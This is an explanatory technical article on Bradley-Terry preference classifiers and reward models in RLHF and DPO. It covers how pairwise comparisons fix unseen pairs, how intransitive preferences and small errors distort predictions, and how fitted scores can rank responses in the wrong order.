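# Errors of Bradley-Terry preference classifiers and their effect on preference optimisation

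## What a Bradley-Terry preference classifier is and how it is used in training

A Bradley-Terry preference classifier is a statistical model that predicts which of two items people will prefer. It gives each item a score and computes the probability of a preference from the difference between the two scores. The underlying model is nearly a century old and was first used to rate chess players. Researchers have also used it to train AI systems since 2017, and it is now a standard part of training large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In this training, the items are alternative responses to a prompt, and the scores determine which responses become more likely.

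The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single score for each response can account for people's preferences in every comparison. Its predictions for responses A and B and for responses B and C therefore determine its prediction for A and C. If people's preferences don't fit this assumption, a classifier can closely match the comparisons in its training data and still be badly wrong about a pair that the data left out. Preference optimisation, which trains a language model towards preferred responses, can then pass the error on to the language model.

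### From one recorded choice to a probability

Suppose a prompt asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model produces two responses. Response A compares sunlight to a bag of mixed marbles, and response B is an accurate paragraph about the scattering of short wavelengths. A labeler, whose job is to judge responses, reads both and picks A. This adds one record to the dataset, containing the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The record usually doesn't include how much better A was, or why.

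The classifier is a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. In the literature on language models the score often goes by the name "reward", and the classifier by the name "reward model". The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a preference probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$.

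The score difference can also be recovered from the probability. A probability of 0.77 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is again 1.2. For any probability $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is called the log-odds, and under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal the score difference. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness to which person is asked. On that reading, 0.77 means that 77% of people would pick A, and each of them may be quite certain.

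Fitting the scores is a matter of minimising the logistic loss, which for one record is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the scores above, the labeler's choice of A gives a loss of 0.26, whereas a choice of B would have given 1.46. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the classifier gave to the rejected response. An expected choice therefore moves the scores less (slope magnitude 0.23 here) than a surprising one (0.77).

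If a hundred people judge the same pair and seventy choose A, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the difference equals 0.7, which is a difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. So for a single pair, minimising the loss recovers the true proportion. In the limit of unlimited data, the same holds for all pairs together if the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, as Azar and colleagues note, but that condition is the source of the trouble.

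### Why only differences matter

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives A 7.0 and B 5.8. The difference is still 1.2, so the prediction and the loss do not change, and no number of comparisons can determine whether a constant has been added to every score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the usual remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to fix one item's score at zero. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the difference to 2.4 and raises the probability to 0.92, so comparisons do provide information about the spread of the scores.

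Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the preference probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. So if a classifier gives a poem a score of 3 and a piece of code written for a different prompt a score of 1, this does not show that the poem is the better response.

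### From chess to language models

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it was named after them. In its older form, each item has a positive strength, and an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability $3/(3+1)$. Taking the logarithm of the strength as the score gives the sigmoid formula above. Elo chess ratings use the same curve in different units. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the score difference of 1.2 in the example would be about 208 points.

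Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the Bradley-Terry model into modern AI with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward for the task. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the one they preferred in each pair. A neural network learned rewards from these choices, and the sum of the rewards over a clip was that clip's score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts behaviour to collect more reward, then trained the agents on the network's output. The paper explicitly compares the scores to Elo points.

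In one modification, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people keep making mistakes however large the true difference is. This caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95%, a limit that the plain logistic loss doesn't have.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to text, in particular to summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

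In a test that split labelers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the classifiers did roughly as well as another labeler would have. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. A classifier that predicts 0.55 where the true share is 0.95 counts as correct, so accuracy doesn't measure how good the probabilities are.

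### How developers train reward models now

The training method has changed little, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard version. A transformer (the neural network design behind current language models) reads the prompt and one response, and its output at the final token (a word or piece of a word) is the score. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over a fixed dataset of pairs. The labels come from human annotators, from a language model with suitable instructions, or from both.

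The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revision dated November 2026) describes how developers build and train these classifiers in practice. They attach a small linear layer to an existing language model, and this layer converts the model's last internal state into a single score. They usually train on the data only once, because reward models overfit easily. Most also discard whatever the labelers recorded about the strength of a preference. Meta used this information in Llama 2 by requiring a larger score difference for a clearer preference, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

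According to Lambert, learning from preferences is now one of three main parts of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable product. The other two are imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Errors of Bradley-Terry classifiers mainly affect preference learning, where no answer key exists and quality is a matter of judgment.

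### Two uses of the classifier: RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps the classifier as a separate network. The language model in training, or policy, writes responses to prompts, the classifier scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, the model from which training starts. RLHF then seeks the policy that maximises

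$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, equal to $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those responses. A response that is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy has a log ratio of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, which gives a penalty of 0.139 if $\tau$ is 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues give the related reason that the classifier is accurate only for responses like those in its training data.

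The free constants don't change the best policy here either, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises the first term by the same amount for every policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, has no separate reward model. It may therefore look like a way around the Bradley-Terry classifier, but the classifier is still there. The derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for a given $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

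$$r(x,y) = \tau\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the factor that makes the policy's probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible responses, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is just another per-prompt constant, and it cancels in the difference between two scores. What remains can go straight into the logistic loss:

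$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\tau$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference as the score, so in DPO the policy is itself the classifier. (The symbol $\tau$ follows Azar and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for the same coefficient.)

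In DPO, any change in a predicted preference also changes what the language model is likely to write. For DPO to predict the preference for A at 0.77, the implicit scores must differ by 1.2. With $\tau = 0.1$, the log-ratios must then differ by 12, so the policy must raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of about 160,000. This is less drastic than it sounds for a response of several hundred tokens, because many small changes multiply.

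### Transitivity, cycles and classifiers that read both responses

A is preferred to B when more than half of people would choose A over B. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. They form a cycle if A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Bradley-Terry classifier cannot represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

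The sigmoid does not cause this. Fang and colleagues show that a whole family of models based on score differences has a stronger property: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as either of the other two. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the log-odds to add up along the chain (additivity), and transitive preferences can violate this requirement.

The way developers collect data can hide cycles. A labeler who ranks nine responses in order cannot express a cycle, even if comparing the 36 pairs separately would have produced one. Cycles can then appear only when developers pool the rankings of several people.

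A joint classifier reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a preference between them, instead of scoring each response on its own. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a joint classifier can in principle give each pair its own probability, whereas a scalar classifier derives all 45 probabilities from nine independent score differences. NVIDIA used a joint classifier to train its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano*. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this judge is itself a language model. It first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and places the pair on a six-point scale that runs from the first response being "far superior" to the second being "far superior".

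This freedom means that a joint classifier can contradict itself. A scalar classifier that gives A over B a probability of 0.77 must give B over A 0.23, since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. A joint classifier has no such constraint, and it may favour whichever response comes first. NVIDIA's developers trained their judge on every pair in both orders to counter this tendency. *ConsistRM* (2026), a paper on training such judges, reports results on one benchmark where, for the same reason, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge reaches it in both orders. A joint classifier can also return a cycle over three responses, and one cannot tell from the output alone whether the cycle is in people's preferences or is the judge's mistake.

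Reinforcement learning still needs a reward for each response. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a later NVIDIA model, describes a judge that compares all pairs of the policy's responses to a prompt. The developers then aggregate the results into one reward per response, which depends on the other responses the policy wrote.

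## How two comparisons fix the third

For any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the score differences of a Bradley-Terry classifier obey an identity that training cannot change:

$$r(A) - r(C) = \big[r(A) - r(B)\big] + \big[r(B) - r(C)\big].$$

Under the model, each of these differences equals the log-odds of a preference. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that a person prefers A to B, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

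$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

The addition rule for log-odds means that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

The additivity rule also implies the Bradley-Terry model, so it is an equivalent way to state the model without scores. Hamilton and colleagues describe how Good, in 1955, took the rule as an axiom and derived the model from it. Suppose B has a score of zero and every other response has a score equal to its log-odds against B. If the rule holds for every triple, the difference between any two responses' scores equals the log-odds between them.

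### A perfect fit with one pair missing

For the earlier prompt about the blue sky, response A is the marble analogy and response B is the accurate paragraph on scattering. A third response, C, is a lively story about light that gets one detail wrong. If 99% of people choose A over B, because a six-year-old could not follow B, and 60% choose B over C, the log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41. They add up to about 5.0, so the classifier must predict that A beats C with probability 0.993.

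Now suppose that no labeler compared A with C. With enough comparisons of the other two pairs, training brings the score differences to 4.60 and 0.41, and no classifier could achieve a lower loss on those pairs. The true share of people who choose A over C might be 0.99, 0.60 or 0.30. The training data would be the same in all three cases, so the classifier would predict 0.993 each time. Testing it on new comparisons of A with B and of B with C would not reveal an error in this prediction either.

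*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines a set of preference data as representable by a Bradley-Terry model if some score function matches the preference probability of every pair that has a positive chance of appearing in the data. Pairs that never appear impose no condition. If a chain of nine comparisons links ten responses, scores can match any nine probabilities for those comparisons, and those scores then determine the probabilities for the other 36 pairs.

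Two comparisons fix the third in any model that turns a score difference into a probability through a fixed, strictly increasing curve. The choice of curve changes only the third probability's value. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, gives 0.995 for the same two inputs.

Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Jech an argument for the forced value. Suppose A and C can only be compared through B. A is credited with a win when A beats B and B beats C, C is credited with a win when both results go the other way, and any other outcome is left undecided. In the example, A wins with probability 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 and C with probability 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. The ratio is 148.5 to 1, which gives the forced value of 0.993. Jech presented this as the one correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim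 that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument is sensible if a comparison depends only on how good each response is. But it assumes that A's win over B and B's win over C can be counted as a win for A over C, and that assumption is what is in dispute.

Inferring the third comparison from the other two is sometimes safe. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reproduces the choices of 303 students between six European universities. Among students with a preference, London was chosen over Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris over Milan by 121 to 59. The addition rule then predicts that 81% would choose London over Milan, and 80% did. The rule does less well for Paris, Milan and St. Gallen, where it predicts that 66% would choose Paris over St. Gallen, but 58% did. With samples of this size, chance could account for much of that gap.

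### Three possible truths and three grades of transitivity

How wrong the prediction of 0.993 is depends on the true probability that A beats C. The three candidates correspond to different ways preferences can be orderly. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, defined two of these, weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C with probability at least one half. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that probability to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. Additivity is stricter still, because it fixes the exact value.

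| True share for A over C | Weak | Strong | Additivity | Error in log-odds | Average loss at 0.993 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | holds | holds | fails | 0.41 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| 0.60 | holds | fails | fails | 4.60 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | fails | fails | fails | 5.85 | 3.51 | 0.61 |

At 0.99, people find A much easier to follow than either B or C, and B's small advantage over C adds nothing to A's lead. This violation puts the forced prediction off by only a third of a percentage point and hardly changes the loss.

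A true figure of 0.60 has an equally ordinary explanation. A and B are both accurate but differ greatly in readability, so the choice between them is lopsided. A and C are both readable, and the choice between them turns on a minor error that only some people mind. The preferences still put A first, B second and C third, and the classifier gets that order right. Its probability is far off, though. A classifier that answered 0.50 for A against C would have an average loss of 0.69 on that pair, about a third of the loss at the forced value. (The figure of 0.60 also meets an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which asks only that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.)

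If the true figure is 0.30, the preferences form a cycle. This could happen if people notice the mistake in C only when they read it beside B's careful account. When they read C beside A, they miss the mistake, and 70% prefer C, the livelier story. The classifier is then nearly certain that people prefer A to C, although most prefer C.

The errors in the fifth column are distances between the true log-odds and the forced ones. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses the same distance, with a sign, as its measure of intransitivity. The paper counts any departure from the Bradley-Terry value as intransitive, so even the harmless 0.99 is slightly intransitive. A related quantity, triangle-curl, is the squared sum of the true log-odds around a triangle, averaged over many triples.

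The classifier does not contradict itself in any of these cases, because a scalar classifier's probabilities for the three pairs always agree with one set of scores. Instead, its forced prediction for A and C conflicts with the preferences of the people it is supposed to represent. Detecting the error therefore requires human comparisons of A with C, since checking the classifier's outputs against each other will never reveal a contradiction.

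### Would a different curve help?

The grades are nested (*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, 2020), and all models based on score differences satisfy the strong form. It does not follow that replacing the sigmoid with a better curve would let such a model fit any preferences that satisfy the strong form.

That is nearly true for three responses. Davidson and Marschak showed that, in this case, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that there are scores whose differences rank the pairs in the same order as their probabilities. If the true probability that A is preferred to C were 0.991, for instance, some curve would fit all three pairs exactly, but the sigmoid would not.

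With four items, there may be no single scale that fits all the preferences. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars, numbered in order of comfort, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so on any single scale the gap between 1 and 2 must be wider than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that car 1 must beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it travels 12 kilometres further per litre.

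These preferences contain no cycle and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, yet no combination of scores and curve reproduces them. The cause is a second criterion that matters in some comparisons and not in others, which is not unusual when people judge text. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for any number of items from four upwards, there are strongly transitive preferences for which even the best model of this family has an average squared error above a constant that doesn't shrink as items are added.

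Developers can also arrange for additivity to hold in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that it holds if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad one. This guarantees a clean fit, but the classifier learns which source a response probably came from, and people comparing two responses directly might not prefer the one with the higher score.

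### When small errors grow

So far the classifier had the two training pairs exactly right and the people's preferences did not fit the model. A second kind of error arises even when they do fit. The two probabilities are estimates, and a small mistake in one of them can turn into a large mistake about the third pair. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out when this happens. For probabilities, the addition rule reads

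$$p_{AC} = \frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}}{p_{AB}\,p_{BC} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})},$$

and its derivative with respect to $p_{AB}$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{BC}(1-p_{BC})}{\big[p_{AB}\,p_{BC} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})\big]^2}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli call $p_{AC}$ *M-sensitive* to $p_{AB}$ at a given point if the magnitude of this derivative exceeds $M$. Where the magnitude exceeds 5, a tiny error in the probability for A and B produces an error more than five times as large in the probability for A and C.

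The same derivative equals $p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})$ divided by $p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})$. Raising A's score shifts the log-odds of both pairs by the same amount, and this shift changes a probability near one half much more than one near 0 or 1. A small error in $p_{AB}$ therefore produces a larger error in $p_{AC}$ whenever $p_{AC}$ is closer to one half than $p_{AB}$ is.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02, so A and C are both much better than B. The rule gives 0.67 for A over C, and the derivative of this value with respect to the probability for A over B is about 22. Xu and Kankanhalli then consider two trained classifiers whose probabilities for A over B are off by 1%, one at 0.9999 and one at 0.9801. The paper gives the resulting predictions for A over C as 0.96 and 0.50, and later gives 0.95 instead of 0.96 for the same inputs. Both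 0.96 and 0.95 are wrong. The formula gives 0.995 for an input of 0.9999, and the printed values would fit an input of about 0.999. The correct swing, from 0.50 to 0.995, is somewhat larger than the one the paper reports.

Both deviations are 1%, but they change the odds by very different amounts. Going from 0.99 to 0.9801 halves the odds, while going from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies them by a hundred. If the true share is 0.99, the overestimate raises the average logistic loss by 0.036 and the underestimate by only 0.003. With plenty of data, training would correct the overestimate. But if fifty people judge the pair, there is a 61% chance that all fifty choose A, and then the data contain no evidence against 0.9999 or any higher figure.

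Amplification requires two strong preferences that nearly cancel along the chain, with A and C either both beating B easily or both losing to it badly. For the derivative to exceed 2, the probability for A over B must be above 0.85 and that for B over C below 0.33, or the mirror image. For it to exceed 10, the limits are 0.974 and 0.091.

The central example has no such opposition, since A beats B and B beats C. The derivative with respect to the share for A over B is about 0.67, so an error in that share produces a smaller error in the prediction. The derivative with respect to the share for B over C is only 0.03. If that share rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the forced prediction for A over C would move from 0.993 to 0.996. The prediction may be badly wrong, but it is very stable, so retraining the classifier with a different random seed would probably not reveal the error.

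### How common are the sensitive cases?

Xu and Kankanhalli write that the sensitive regions are "not negligible even for fairly large values" of $M$. Their own formula allows a check. If the two known probabilities are the sides of a unit square, the region where the derivative exceeds $M$ has the area

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\ln\frac{\sqrt{M}+1}{\sqrt{M}-1}.$$

This is about 7% of the square for $M = 2$, 1.2% for $M = 5$ and 0.3% for $M = 10$. The region that contains their example, with $M = 20$, covers less than 0.1%. If all combinations of probabilities are equally likely, the claim is fair for mild amplification but hard to defend for large amplification.

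They are not equally likely, of course, so the answer depends on how often trained classifiers give probabilities near the edges. Limited data pushes them there. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, discuss data for which the best-fitting probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. The simplest case is a pair in which every recorded choice went the same way, and a pair with only one label is always like that. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and proposes a training penalty that keeps them away from the boundary. (What unbounded score gaps do to the language model in training is a matter for the discussion of RLHF and DPO.)

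Xu and Kankanhalli tested two reward models on 8,552 pairs from the test set of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a public collection of human choices between chatbot responses. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen response a probability of 0.99 or more in 1,795 pairs (21%), and only 43% of its predictions fell between 0.10 and 0.90. A much smaller model from the OpenAssistant project gave a probability that high in 167 pairs (2%), and 82% of its predictions fell in the middle range. If predictions were spread evenly, 80% would fall in that range, so the area formula is a reasonable guide for the OpenAssistant model and probably understates the risk for NVIDIA's.

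Not all of these extreme predictions reflect near-unanimous preferences. NVIDIA's model gave one response at least a 90% probability of being preferred in 4,916 pairs, but the labeler had chosen the other response in 1,547 of them (31%). If the probabilities were right, that share would be below 10%. For the OpenAssistant model, it was about 6%.

These counts are for single pairs, however, and amplification requires two extreme pairs that share a response, with that response winning both comparisons or losing both. The paper doesn't measure how often that happens, but it is plausible for two good answers to each beat the same poor one. If labelers compared the good answers only with the poor one, the classifier's choice between the good answers depends on the difference between two near-certain wins.

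### Evidence from trained models

Xu and Kankanhalli also constructed a case with NVIDIA's reward model. The prompt, from the same test set, asks for a poison that would make someone ill. One response asks why the user wants to know, and the model preferred it to a long, harmful answer with probability 0.9993. Adding a sentence of reluctance to this question lowered the probability to 0.9820. The researchers then shortened the harmful answer to a hint that still pointed towards poisonous herbs. The model preferred the original question to the hint with probability 0.95, but preferred the reluctant version to the hint with probability only 0.44.

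The extra sentence lowered the response's score by about 3.3, which is a large drop for a small change of wording, so nothing was amplified on the scale of scores. The drop was nearly invisible in the comparison with the long harmful answer, because both probabilities were close to 1, but it was visible in the comparison with the hint. Lopsided comparisons can therefore hide large errors in the scores, and a classifier can look accurate on such pairs while still ranking close competitors badly.

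In a further experiment, the researchers used DPO to train a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. For one pair of animals, 99% of the examples favoured the same animal. For a second pair, the share varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The data left out the third pair. The researchers repeated this for all six orderings of the animals, with three random seeds each, and asked every trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. The preference on the missing pair sometimes jumped from near 0% to near 100% after a comparatively small change in the data. When the researchers replaced the 99% with 50%, this preference changed more gradually.

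This fits the theory only loosely. With one share at 0.99, the formula gives a forced value that rises from 0 to 0.84 between the settings 0 and 0.05, so almost the whole jump should occur there. Only these two of the 21 settings lie in the range where errors grow. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large shifts occurred outside the sensitive regions, and suggest language model biases and optimisation difficulties as possible reasons. Another difficulty is that each question names the two animals on offer, so the three pairs belong to different prompts, while the addition rule applies only to the scores of responses to the same prompt. Any effect on the missing pair therefore came through the language model's generalisation, which the arithmetic does not govern.

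According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers can model strong preferences faithfully and accept the sensitivity, or weaken those preferences to gain robustness. They think the sensitivity may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, but less so in a general-purpose one.

They also suggest collecting longer rankings and fitting the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of $K$ responses. The model fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The paper proves that for $K > 2$ this model has smaller sensitive regions than Bradley-Terry for every $M > 1$. At $M = 2$ they cover at most 4% of the square, compared with 7% for Bradley-Terry.

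For Plackett-Luce, though, the theorem measures how the probability of one complete ranking responds to the probability of another. The model still gives each response a single score and reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula for any two responses, so the forced value for A over C and its sensitivity to the other two pairs are unchanged. Rankings may instead help because a labeler who ranks A, B and C has also compared A with C. The classifier then has data on all three pairs, but if the preferences are not additive, no set of scores can match all three.

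## What the fitted scores converge to when preferences do not fit the model

When the true log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C don't sum to those of preferring A to C, the fitted scores have some error even with unlimited comparisons of all three pairs. Minimising the logistic loss spreads this error over the pairs, and how much each pair gets depends on how often labelers compared each one. The fitted scores can put two responses in the wrong order even when people's preferences contain no cycle.

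### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve responses $i$ and $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that people prefer $i$, and let $\hat p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ be the classifier's prediction. With unlimited data, the average loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\big[p_{ij}\log \hat p_{ij} + (1-p_{ij})\log(1-\hat p_{ij})\big].$$

A small increase in $r_i$ changes this loss at the rate $\sum_j q_{ij}(\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij})$. At the minimum the rate is zero for every response, so

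$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,\hat p_{ij} = \sum_j q_{ij}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The right-hand side is the share of all comparisons that response $i$ wins in the data, and the left-hand side is the share that the classifier predicts. The trained classifier therefore predicts every response's total wins correctly, but it can be wrong about any individual pair.

If labelers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by total wins. When response $i$ has a higher score than response $k$, the classifier predicts that $i$ does better than $k$ against every other response and beats $k$ more than half the time. The predicted win total is therefore higher for $i$ than for $k$, and so is the observed total, because each response's predicted and observed totals are equal.

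This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for Bradley-Terry classifiers trained on uniformly chosen pairs. Their proof includes a small penalty on large scores, without which the loss may have no minimum. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that with this penalty a response's observed win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a term proportional to its score, so the scores still rank responses by observed win rate.

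### A transitive example with the wrong winner

Suppose response 1 is short, responses 2 and 3 are long, and response 3 also contains an obvious mistake. Of the people asked, 55% prefer the short answer to both long ones, and the other 45% prefer both long ones to the short answer. Between the two long answers, 95% prefer response 2. The majority preferences are transitive, with response 1 first and response 3 last, and each person can have a consistent ranking.

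With equal comparison frequencies, response 1 has 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 wins, response 2 has 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, and response 3 has 0.50. Response 2 must therefore get the highest score. Solving the fitting condition with the score of response 3 fixed at zero gives about 0.89 for response 1 and 1.33 for response 2. The classifier then predicts that response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.39 and response 3 with probability 0.71, and that response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.79. It predicts the right winner in both pairs that include response 3, but the wrong winner between responses 1 and 2, which is the pair that decides first place.

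The average loss of this fit is 0.595, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.525. The best scores that don't put response 2 ahead of response 1 have a loss of 0.606, so the loss favours the wrong order only slightly. It does so because the large lead of response 2 over response 3 affects the loss more than the small lead of response 1 over response 2. An accuracy test would hardly reveal the mistake, since the classifier agrees with 65% of individual choices and the best possible figure is 68%.

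The example belongs to a family defined by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability $\gamma$ each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$, where both values exceed one half. They computed the scores for a grid of values and found a significant range in which player 2 was rated above player 1. The win totals give the exact boundary. Player 1 has $2\gamma$ wins and player 2 has $1 - \gamma + \delta$, so the fit reverses them when

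$$\delta > 3\gamma - 1.$$

For $\gamma = 0.55$, a $\delta$ above 0.65 is enough to cause a reversal. If $\gamma$ is at least two thirds, no reversal can happen. Reversals occur for one sixth of all combinations of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ between one half and one.

The fitted scores rank responses correctly if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and labelers compare all pairs equally often. Strong stochastic transitivity means that a response that beats another does at least as well against every third response, so it wins more comparisons in total and gets a higher score. The fitted probabilities can still be wrong.

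### How the comparison distribution moves the error

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes the same fit in terms of distance. It proves that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between true and predicted preferences:

$$L = C + \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right].$$

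The constant $C$ is the loss that remains when every probability is right, 0.525 in the example. Training can only reduce the second term, so it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, which is called their KL projection. The weights $q_{ij}$ are the comparison distribution, so an error of a given size adds more to the loss on pairs that labelers compare more often.

With three responses, the size of the error on each pair is inversely proportional to how often labelers compare that pair. The fitting condition requires the frequency-weighted errors on each response's two pairs to cancel, so $q_{ij}\,|\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij}|$ is the same for all three pairs. With equal frequencies, every prediction in the example is off by 0.16. If labelers compare one pair a tenth as often as each of the others, the error on that pair is ten times as large as on the others.

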